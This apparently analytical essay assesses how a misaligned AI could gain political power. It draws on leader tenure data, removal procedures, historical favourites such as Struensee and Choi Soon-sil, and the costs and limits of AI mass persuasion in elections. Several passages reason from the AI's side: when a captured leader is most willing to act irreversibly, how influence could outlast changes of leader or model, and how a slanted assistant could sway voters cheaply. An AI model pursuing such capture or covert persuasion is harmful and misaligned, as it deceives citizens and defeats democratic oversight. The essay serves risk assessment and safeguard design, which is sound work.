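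In practice, a leader's chance of losing office changes over time. A prime minister who has just won an election is safer than one who faces voters next month, and dictators become harder to remove with time. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found that since 1992, dictators who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least 20 years ended up ruling for a median of 30 years.

The 5.5 percent figure also describes only the most durable autocracies, since Berry and Fowler put any country that was ever a democracy during the period in another group. Turnover was 19.6 percent in the 89 countries that switched between democracy and autocracy, so a starting estimate for a shaky dictatorship should be much closer to 20 percent than to 5. Berry and Fowler also assigned each year to whoever held office for most of it, so their count omits very brief tenures, such as that of a prime minister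 who lasted seven weeks. QoG's *Number of years the leader in office continuously* has data for individual countries up to 2023.

The typical tenure of company leaders falls between those of leaders under the two kinds of government. Berry and Fowler found that 11.4 percent of chief executives at large US firms changed each year, a rate at which half would be replaced in just under six years. An AI that had won over the head of its own developer could therefore expect its influence to last longer than if it had won over an elected president.

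### Term limits

A term limit sets in advance the date a captured leader must leave office, unless the leader finds a way around it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite political scientist Kristin McKie's finding that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018 tried to stay, and that about half of those who tried failed. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* follows 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. Its researchers, in a summary in Democracy Chronicles' *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*, also report that about a third tried, but that two-thirds of those succeeded. These findings imply that between 17 and 22 percent of the leaders who reached their limit overstayed, and that roughly four in five left on time.

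Courts seldom stop leaders from evading term limits. In Nicaragua, judges accepted President Daniel Ortega's argument that term limits violated his human rights. The same research team found in Defense One (2020) that courts tend to approve every kind of evasion, with the important exception of Colombia. There, the Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from extending his time in office a second time.

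Leaders who get past a term limit usually stay for a long time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, and 12 stayed for at least another decade or died in office. A country whose leader evades a limit should therefore move from the democratic rows of the table toward the autocratic ones. Limits that hold also have a drawback, because a president who can't run again has less reason to fear the voters.

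Leaders can also keep power after they formally step down. Vladimir Putin remained the most powerful person in Russia while Dmitry Medvedev was president from 2008 to 2012. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president in 2019 but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, forced him out of that post and had the intelligence chief, a Nazarbayev ally, arrested. An AI that had captured Nazarbayev would have kept much of its influence for almost three years after his resignation, then lost it within days.

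### What changes when a leader dies

How much influence an AI loses when its leader leaves power depends on how much the leader mattered. This is hard to measure, because leaders often lose office when the economy is doing badly, and growth may then recover no matter who takes over. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy. They found 77 such deaths in data on 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, and could use 57 of them to estimate effects on growth.

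For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders made no difference, these changes in growth would vary about as much as the country's usual ups and downs. Their variance was 31 percent larger than that. We can estimate the size of a leader's effect from this excess, the usual variation in annual growth (a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points) and the five-year window: √(0.312 × 0.06² ÷ 5) is about 0.015. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make the economy 16 percent larger after a decade than under an average leader.

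Average growth did not change after the deaths, since some countries got a better leader and others a worse one. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. When Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the change of leader was the cause.

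The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Growth changed strongly after the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but not after the deaths of 15 who ruled with them. Inflation also changed after autocrats died. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict, but it may be too rare for their sample to show whether leaders' deaths affect it.

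This suggests that capturing a ruler without a party gives an AI the most influence but the least security, because so much depends on one person's health. Where rulers had parties, the result may have come from the party restraining the ruler, or from it choosing a successor who wanted the same things. In the second case, an AI that had won over the party's leadership as well as the ruler would lose little when the ruler died.

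Fifty-seven deaths is a small sample, and later research only partly supports the finding. Berry and Fowler used all leaders instead of only those who died. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times and found that growth matched the real order better than the shuffled ones. Their estimate was the same, about 1.5 points, and they too found little evidence of an effect in stable democracies. But in *Leader value added* (2025), Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that autocrats were not much more likely than democrats to stand out as good or bad.

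Even if the contrast is real, a captured democratic leader could still do harm. Berry and Fowler suggest that democracies may consistently choose good leaders, so replacing one with another changes little even though each has real power. A captured leader could be very different from those democracies usually choose. Growth is also a crude measure of power. In Berry and Fowler's data, US governors had no detectable effect on their states' incomes, but they did affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime. A president could abolish a safety test for AI models without visibly changing national income.

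Some of what a leader does outlasts the leader, though promises seem fragile. Goemans and colleagues studied 122 repeated international crises and found that an earlier settlement made a challenger more willing to comply or compromise only if the same leader had been involved before. New leaders disregarded it. Laws last longer because every veto player has to agree to repeal them. An assessor should therefore estimate separately how long an AI could keep its hold over a leader and how long the resulting decisions would remain in force.

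### Struensee's Denmark

Johann Friedrich Struensee lost power while the king he controlled, Christian VII of Denmark, stayed on the throne. Christian was an absolute monarch and severely mentally ill. Struensee, a German physician, joined his travelling household in 1768, gained his trust, and became the lover of the queen, Caroline Matilda. According to Saho (2024), Struensee abolished the Royal Council, whose members might have objected to his plans, in December 1770, and in July 1771 he took a cabinet post that let him sign documents in the king's name.

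Struensee dominated domestic policy for 16 months. Academic.ru's *Johann Friedrich Struensee* counts 1,069 cabinet orders in the last ten months, from 20 March 1771 to 16 January 1772, about 3.5 a day. He abolished torture, press censorship and the death penalty for several offences, ended the preference for nobles in state offices, and gave children born outside marriage the same rights as others. Many people today would call this good government, and an AI might likewise begin with popular or sensible reforms.

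Struensee made enemies much faster than he made supporters. Nobles lost privileges, officials lost posts, and the free press filled with attacks on him. Copyright History's *Commentary on documents sc_1770, sc_1771 & sc_1773* describes how he ended censorship on 14 September 1770 but restricted the press again on 7 October 1771. That December he disbanded the royal foot guards, who mutinied.

Struensee's authority rested entirely on King Christian's name, so his enemies could turn it against him once they reached the king. Early on 17 January 1772, after a court ball, conspirators allied with the king's stepmother, Juliana Maria, woke Christian and forced him to sign orders, according to Flantzer (2020). Soldiers arrested Struensee and his associate Enevold Brandt, and both were beheaded by the end of April for crimes against the king's majesty.

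The new government restored a council, and in October 1773 it introduced new controls on the press. In 1776 it reserved public offices for people born in the king's lands, partly in reaction to foreigners like Struensee. Some of Struensee's changes lasted, including a cut in the number of religious holidays. Removing him also didn't stop the next adviser from using the king in the same way. Ove Høegh-Guldberg, one of the conspirators, ruled through cabinet orders in the name of the same incapacitated king, as Struensee had, until the king's 16-year-old son ousted him in 1784.

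Similar backlashes ended the careers of many royal favourites. English barons killed Piers Gaveston, the favourite of Edward II, in 1312, and Russian nobles murdered Grigori Rasputin in December 1916. People who lose access to a ruler have a strong motive to remove whoever replaced them. An AI would provoke less of some kinds of envy, since it needs no titles, estates or jobs for relatives. But a minister whose memos no longer reach the president would still resent it.

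Famous falls are a biased sample of how dominant advisers' careers end. Cardinal Richelieu directed the French government for 18 years and died in office in 1642, and William Cecil served Elizabeth I of England for 40 years. Historians tend to call such advisers statesmen, not favourites. Suppose that 20 of 100 dominant advisers fall violently and 80 die or retire in peace, and that history books cover 90 percent of the falls but only 10 percent of the quiet careers. A reader would find 18 falls and 8 quiet careers, and would conclude that 69 percent of such advisers fall when the true figure is 20 percent.

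### Ways to remove a captured leader

Modern constitutions offer lawful ways to remove a leader, but none of their authors had in mind a healthy leader who trusts the wrong adviser. In the United States, the 25th Amendment deals with a president who cannot do the job. When the president does not step aside voluntarily, it works as follows:

1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the 15 executive departments (at least eight) declare in writing to the leaders of both chambers of Congress that the president is unable to carry out the office. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
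2. The president can reply in writing that no inability exists, and then takes the powers back unless the vice president and a majority of the department heads repeat their declaration within four days.
3. If they do, Congress has to assemble within 48 hours if it isn't already in session, and then has 21 days to decide.
4. The president stays out of power only if two-thirds of both chambers vote for it, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Otherwise the president returns.

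Nobody has ever used this procedure against a president's will. The amendment doesn't define "unable", and a captured president might be energetic, coherent and sure of every decision. The people who have to act first owe their jobs to the president, who can dismiss any department heads who seem likely to sign. If these officials rely on the same AI as the president, they may see nothing wrong. However, the first step could take away a president's powers within minutes of the signatures.

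Removing a president by impeachment requires a simple majority in the House of Representatives and two-thirds of the Senate, which has never convicted a president. Impeachment takes fewer votes than a contested use of the 25th Amendment, but Congress has to accuse the president of "high crimes and misdemeanors", and believing bad advice is not a crime.

Votes of no confidence suit the problem better because members of parliament do not have to prove that anyone has captured the prime minister. In most parliamentary systems, a majority can remove the government for any reason, including a loss of trust in the prime minister's judgment. In 1979 the British House of Commons brought down James Callaghan's government by a single vote. Germany makes removal harder because its parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time. Members may also hesitate if the vote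 could lead to an election in which they lose their own seats.

Where no formal procedure for removing a leader works, insiders sometimes use force or the threat of it. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964. Zimbabwe's army ousted Robert Mugabe in 2017 after he seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him, so the coup was partly a reaction to her influence over him. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that, among dictators who had been in power for 20 years or more after the Cold War, coups ended the rule of only 10 percent, while protests ended the rule of 24 percent and 31 percent died in office.

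Rulers have good reason to resist a coup. In the Archigos dataset, only about 20 percent of leaders whom domestic opponents removed irregularly escaped exile, prison and death in the following year. Goemans and colleagues argue that a leader who expects such punishment may sensibly gamble heavily to avoid it, for example by escalating a war. An AI that wants a captured dictator to take a single irreversible action might therefore find the dictator most willing when a coup is close, just before the AI loses its hold.

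### Park Geun-hye and Choi Soon-sil

South Korea removed a president largely because of a friend's influence over her. Park Geun-hye, the daughter of the dictator Park Chung-hee, met the leader of a religious sect, Choi Tae-min, in the 1970s after an assassin killed her mother. His daughter Choi Soon-sil became one of her closest friends. When Park took office in February 2013, Choi Soon-sil had no public post or security clearance.

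Park's staff nevertheless sent Choi confidential papers, and she edited presidential speeches and influenced appointments. She also profited when large companies, under pressure from the president's office, gave about 77 billion won (roughly $65 million) to two foundations that she effectively controlled. It is unclear how far she shaped policy on larger matters such as defence, so the evidence does not establish full capture. But for years a private person obtained decisions that served her own interests.

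An early warning had little effect. In November 2014 the newspaper Segye Ilbo published a leaked document from the president's office alleging that Choi's former husband was meddling in government. Park dismissed the story as rumour, and prosecutors charged officials over the leak. A police officer involved in the case reportedly told investigators that Choi was the most powerful person in the country and Park only third.

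In the summer of 2016, reporters began to ask why companies had given so much to two new foundations. In September the newspaper Hankyoreh linked Choi to one of them, whose head had run a massage centre she used. Meanwhile, students at Ewha Womans University were protesting, and suspicion grew that the university had given Choi's daughter special treatment. Then reporters from the broadcaster JTBC found a tablet computer in an office that one of Choi's companies had vacated. On 24 October JTBC reported that it held drafts of 44 speeches and statements, many of which Choi had received before Park delivered them. Park apologised the next day.

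Huge weekly protests followed. On 9 December 2016 the National Assembly impeached Park by 234 votes to 56; 200 votes were needed. Her own party held 128 of the 300 seats, so at least 62 of its members voted against her. The vote suspended her at once, and the prime minister took over. On 10 March 2017 all eight sitting judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove her. They found that she had let Choi interfere in state affairs, hidden that interference and abused her power for Choi's benefit.

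Park lost her powers 46 days after the tablet became public, but by the time it did, she had been president for three years and eight months, or 73 percent of her five-year term. Until then, the people who could have removed her didn't know enough to use the strong procedures available to them. An AI with a similar hold over her would have had time to achieve an aim that took three years.

The evidence against Choi came largely from her pursuit of money for her foundations and advantages for her daughter, and a misaligned AI might want neither. It would leave other traces, such as records of its conversations, but only if somebody keeps them and is allowed to read them. The legal case would also be weaker, because a president who gives secret papers to a government-approved AI would usually break no rules, whereas Park broke them by sending such papers to a friend with no clearance.

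### An adviser who stays when leaders leave

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972, under eight presidents. He could keep his position without any one president's friendship because he controlled an organisation they all needed and files that some of them feared. An AI system that a government uses for briefings, drafting and records could become just as hard to replace. Each new leader would inherit it, and officials would not know how to work with anything else.

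Changing leaders often would protect democracies less if new leaders kept the AI and came to trust it as much as the last leader did. If each new leader had a 70 percent chance of doing so, the yearly chance that a change of leader ends the AI's hold in a democracy would fall from 26.9 to 8.1 percent, and the chance that the hold survives ten years would rise from 4 to 43 percent. In an autocracy, the chance that it survives ten years would rise from 57 to 85 percent. Because autocrats stay in office longer, the hold would still be more likely to last ten years in an autocracy than in a democracy, but only about twice as likely instead of 13 times.

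A regime also tends to outlast its leader. *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* puts the half-life of competitive electoral systems at about 17 years, far longer than that of their leaders. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* describes a study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases the regime was still intact a year later, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit. The palace staff would probably keep their jobs and go on using the same software.

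An AI's influence may not last through a change of leader or model. New leaders often distrust whatever their predecessors relied on, particularly after a bitter election, and may switch to another AI supplier. Developers also replace their models often, and a new version may not have the old one's goals. If a government changed models every year, and each new model had an 80 percent chance of sharing the previous one's aims, there would be only an 11 percent chance that those aims would persist through all ten changes in a decade (0.8¹⁰). But a developer's models may closely resemble one another if it trains them in similar ways, and more so if older models help to train newer ones.

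After Hoover's death, Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. A government could set a similar limit for an AI adviser by making its approval lapse whenever the leader changes. Before using the system, the new leader's team would then have to test it, compare its advice with a rival product's, and decide what to do with its stored memory. They should do the comparison early, while some of their staff can still do the work without the system.

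## What it costs to persuade the public

An AI that relies on mass persuasion does not lose everything when one leader falls, but it has to reach many people and change their minds. The first step, contact, means that a persuasive message reaches a person, and the second, acceptance, means that the person comes to agree with it. The political scientist John Zaller separated these steps in 1992, and any estimate of influence has to multiply their rates. If 1 percent of the voters who get a text message start a conversation, and the conversation changes the opinion of 5 percent of those who do, a million texts change 500 opinions.

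Laboratory studies measure only whether people accept a message, because everyone in the experiment sees it, whereas a real voter can delete it unread. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that whether people see a message usually matters more. Popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

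### AI against expert debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all, in which AI out-persuaded expert humans. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

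| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI beat them by 4.6 points. After 43 of them trained with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

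AI's lead came from speed and length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

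Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

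### What makes AI persuasive

The largest study of how AI persuades is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 AI models talked to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective.

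Tailoring the message to the individual added only about 0.4 points. This weakens the leverage argument's claim that an AI gains a lot by studying a few people closely. But the models had at most some demographic and political details and a short explanation of the person's view, far less than an assistant would have after reading a minister's correspondence for a year.

Training for persuasion helped more than tailoring. One method generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points. It made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Developers' safeguards on the largest systems would therefore not stop someone who trained their own model.

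The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to help, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining all the best methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

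Telling a model to use facts may not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried the same instruction on newer systems in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok somewhat more persuasive but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 points to 11.

### Getting people to act

To gain political influence, an AI needs people to act, such as by voting or putting pressure on a politician. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and pig welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who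 signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but individual strategies also ranked differently on the two outcomes. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

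Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An AI might therefore find it easier to get sympathisers to act than to convert opponents. But signing a petition on a screen that is already open takes much less effort than voting, and the impulse to act may be brief. In the fourth experiment on expert persuaders, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

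### The price of a changed opinion

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of both steps. In one experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by about 13 points. About 5 points remained after five weeks. The researchers then estimated the cost of getting such messages to people outside a laboratory.

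| Way of reaching people | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Facebook-style advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid survey website | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The last column is the cost per person divided by the effect. For the first chatbot advertisement, it is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. The AI accounts for about five cents of the $3.68, so cheaper models would hardly reduce the cost.

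The comparison with ordinary campaigning is weaker than it looks because Chen and colleagues reduced the video's measured effect but not the chatbot's. People pay less attention to advertisements at home than in an experiment, so they asked 12 experts how much of the laboratory effect would survive. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent. With the median, the video's effect would be 0.7 points and it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that making no reduction for the chatbot may favor it, since the paid survey participants seemed more willing to engage with it than people who came from the advertisements.

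They also warn that chatbot persuasion is hard to scale up. The survey website had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. The advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, and only 73 of them, or 0.9 percent, sent the chatbot at least two messages. Showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans, roughly half of all adults, would win about 57,000 votes. That estimate may be too high, because a university ran the advertisement and people tend to respond more to universities than to other sponsors.

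### What has changed since 2025

Newer models are more persuasive. In 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, four AI models raised support for the same policy on college fees by 20 points on average, while a human advocate in a short video raised it by 13.5. If the lasting effect has grown by the same proportion, from 5 to 7.5 points, the chatbot's cost falls to between $32 and $49 per persuaded voter. But these experiments measured opinions only right after the conversation.

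Campaigns have also started using chatbots on real voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in 2026, two organisations set up an AI assistant to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. It texted voters the organisers had identified as undecided and offered to answer questions, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. One of the two, Convos, sends mass texts for campaigns, hoping voters will reply and start a conversation, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that AI platforms are also training bots to sound like the candidates and talk to thousands of potential voters at once. Such bots can hold far more conversations than human volunteers, but only with voters who reply.

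The biggest change is in how many people talk to AI without a campaign recruiting them. The 2025 cost estimate cited 121 million daily users across six leading chatbots. In September 2026, OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

### Overturning a 50,000-vote margin

Suppose a candidate is set to lose a state with 5 million adults by 50,000 votes. Each voter who switches takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the loser, so about 25,000 switches would erase the margin. At $48 to $74 each, the switches would cost $1.2 million to $1.9 million. The true cost would be higher.

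A shift in attitude often doesn't change a vote. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that, in a study of the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 will still vote for Trump. Scientific American reports larger shifts in Canada and Poland, but those are also in ratings, not votes. The $48 and $74 figures are an even weaker guide to election results, because they come from opinions about college fees, which might not decide anyone's vote.

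Opponents can also respond, either by running their own chatbots or by attacking the one that is winning voters over. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Those who had first read a warning that its training data favoured the other party were harder to persuade. But simply revealing that a persuader is an AI seems to do little. In the 2025 experiment on college fees, the chatbot was as effective when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human.

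The table adds these problems one at a time. It assumes that half of the changed opinions become votes and that opponents win back 40 percent of those votes, and both figures are invented. The last row uses the 1.9-point effect that remained several months after conversations with AI, instead of the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks.

| Assumption | Opinions to change | Conversations needed | Cost |
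|---|---|---|---|
| Every changed opinion is a switched vote | 25,000 | 500,000 | $1.2–1.9 million |
| Only half become votes | 50,000 | 1 million | $2.4–3.7 million |
| Opponents also win back 40 percent | 83,000 | 1.7 million | $4.0–6.2 million |
| The conversations also take place months before the vote | 83,000 | 4.4 million | $10.5–16.1 million |

A campaign could avoid the problem in the last row by waiting until the final week, when most of the immediate effect would remain on election day. But it would then compete with every other campaign for voters' attention, and advertising prices rise close to an election.

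Getting enough conversations is much harder than raising the money. One of the groups behind the Wisconsin chatbot had raised $5 million for a court election in Pennsylvania the year before, but even the first row requires one adult in ten to have a conversation. If every adult in the state saw the advertisement and 0.9 percent responded, that would produce about 44,000 conversations and 2,200 changed opinions, less than a tenth of what the candidate needs.

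An AI could instead try to get more of the candidate's existing supporters to vote. It would need 50,000 extra voters, because each adds only one vote to the margin. If a conversation raised turnout by 2 percentage points, about a tenth of its effect on petition signing, the AI would need 2.5 million conversations, or roughly one with every supporter in the state.

### An assistant people already use

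These estimates leave out an assistant that people already consult every day. Those people start the conversation themselves, so nobody has to pay for an advertisement or persuade them to reply. According to Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, surveys find that 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. That would be 500,000 to 750,000 people in the example. If all of them used the same slanted assistant and it changed the opinions of 5 percent, it would sway 25,000 to 37,500 people. At five cents per conversation and one conversation per person, the AI would cost at most $37,500 to run.

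With the same invented losses as before, only 7,500 to 11,250 of those changes would become switched votes. That could overturn a margin of 15,000 to 22,500, but not one of 50,000. Competition between assistants would reduce the effect further, unless they all leaned the same way.

The 5 percent is the least certain number here. It comes from a chatbot that openly argued for a policy, while a slanted assistant might only choose which facts to mention when someone asks about a candidate. One such answer could have a smaller effect, but people may ask hundreds of questions over a year. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that the short summaries in search results can shift opinions too, and many people read those without having chosen to consult an AI.

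Trust may also grow with use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers then worked with OpenAI on a more realistic experiment, in which participants talked to an AI daily for a month. That study was not about politics, but a similar one could randomly give some participants a politically slanted assistant and compare their political views with the other participants' at the end.

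Records of ordinary use cannot replace such an experiment. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that conversation logs are more realistic than laboratory data but are not designed to show cause. If users of one assistant move left over a year, the assistant may have influenced them, or people who were already moving left may have preferred it. AI companies also own most of the logs. To estimate a country's exposure to this kind of influence, an assessor can start with the share of voters who ask an assistant about politics and how many of them use the same one.

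Control of a popular model is therefore the scarce resource for mass persuasion through an everyday assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that even where everyone can use persuasive AI, the companies that supply it still decide which positions it will argue for. A misaligned model with many users would have this control from the start, though changing public opinion might not change policy.

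### Would a head of government react in the same way?

These studies tested ordinary people, mostly online volunteers, not heads of government. A 13-point shift in average agreement doesn't mean an AI has a 13 percent chance of winning over a president.

Some of the results suggest that AI's advantage over human persuaders would be smaller with a leader. Its lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. The lead also depended on the AI writing more in the same few minutes, and the humans could not paste in prepared text. A minister's adviser can spend a day on a memo full of facts and may have known the minister for years, whereas the persuaders in the experiments were strangers.

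Other results matter less for leaders than for voters. A persuasive effect that mostly disappears within ten months is a serious problem for someone trying to win a distant election, but a president can sign an order on the day of the conversation. An AI that briefs the president every morning also has regular access, so it can make its case again before the effect fades.

A government could find out more by testing its own officials. It could have some briefed by an AI instructed to favour one option and others by a human adviser with the same instruction, then compare their decisions on an invented case. Repeating the test with officials who have used the AI for a year would show whether familiarity makes them more cautious or more trusting.

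## Whether public opinion or lobbying moves policy

An AI that persuaded millions of people would still need governments to act on their new opinions. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure whether governments respond to public opinion. It concluded that average Americans have almost no independent influence on federal policy, while affluent people and interest groups have a lot. If Gilens and Page are right, persuading ordinary voters would be a poor way to change American policy.

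### Gilens and Page's 1,779 questions

Gilens and his team collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, scored the positions of 43 large interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Gilens and Page then fitted a linear model to predict whether a change happened from these three influences. The table gives their estimates, as reprinted by Bashir (2015), for each influence alone and for all three together.

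| Influence | On its own | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each of the three predicts policy when considered alone, but when all three are considered together, the estimate for average citizens falls almost to zero. In the model, a change that one in five affluent people favoured had about an 18 percent chance of adoption, and one that four in five favoured had about a 45 percent chance.

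The three influences together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. The study also has no data on billionaires or ministers, and its affluent citizens are very different from the powerful few in the leverage argument. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, Enns (2026) compares this to the income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The top tenth of Americans is more than 30 million people, so winning them over would itself be mass persuasion.

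### Why separate influence is hard to measure

Suppose a government decides on 100 proposals, and average and affluent citizens agree about 90 of them. A government that obeyed only average citizens would make the same decisions on those 90 as one that obeyed only the affluent, so only the other ten provide evidence about which group has more influence. Even if each group had an equal chance of getting its way on each of the ten, the affluent would win at least seven about 17 percent of the time.

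Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 policy questions, or 89.6 percent. The affluent got their way on 98 of the remaining 185 questions (53 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points), and middle-income people on the other 87. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the affluent wanted and 26 percent of those that only middle-income people wanted. In 125 of the 185 cases, the group that opposed the change won.

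Gilens responds to this kind of evidence by distinguishing between getting what you want and having influence. Enns had argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that middle-income Americans mostly get acceptable policies because they and the affluent tend to like the same ones. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), Gilens replied that he had often made this point himself, and that people who win only because others agree with them did not cause the result. This matters for mass persuasion because, if average citizens win only when the affluent happen to agree, an AI that changed the minds of average citizens alone would gain no influence over policy.

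The main dispute is whether the data can show how much influence average citizens have. Bashir created artificial data in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent, and found that Gilens and Page's method still put it near zero in over 20 percent of trials. Gilens replied that correlation between the groups' views makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, and that the near-zero results came from errors in the simulation. Bashir had kept only about 5 percent of the artificial datasets, and these had unusually weak links between average citizens' views and policy. Without the errors, the method went wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Gilens's argument seems stronger, though Bashir's separate count of the 185 disagreements stands. In 2016 Gilens and Page wrote in Good Authority that none of the criticisms of their work undermined its central claims.

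Enns's 2026 paper is harder to answer. Gilens had also tried limiting the analysis to policies where support differed by more than 10 points between income groups. A reader's comment on Gelman's *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026) shows how this restriction can mislead. Suppose politicians give both groups equal weight, so that a policy's chance of adoption is the average of the two groups' support.

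| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

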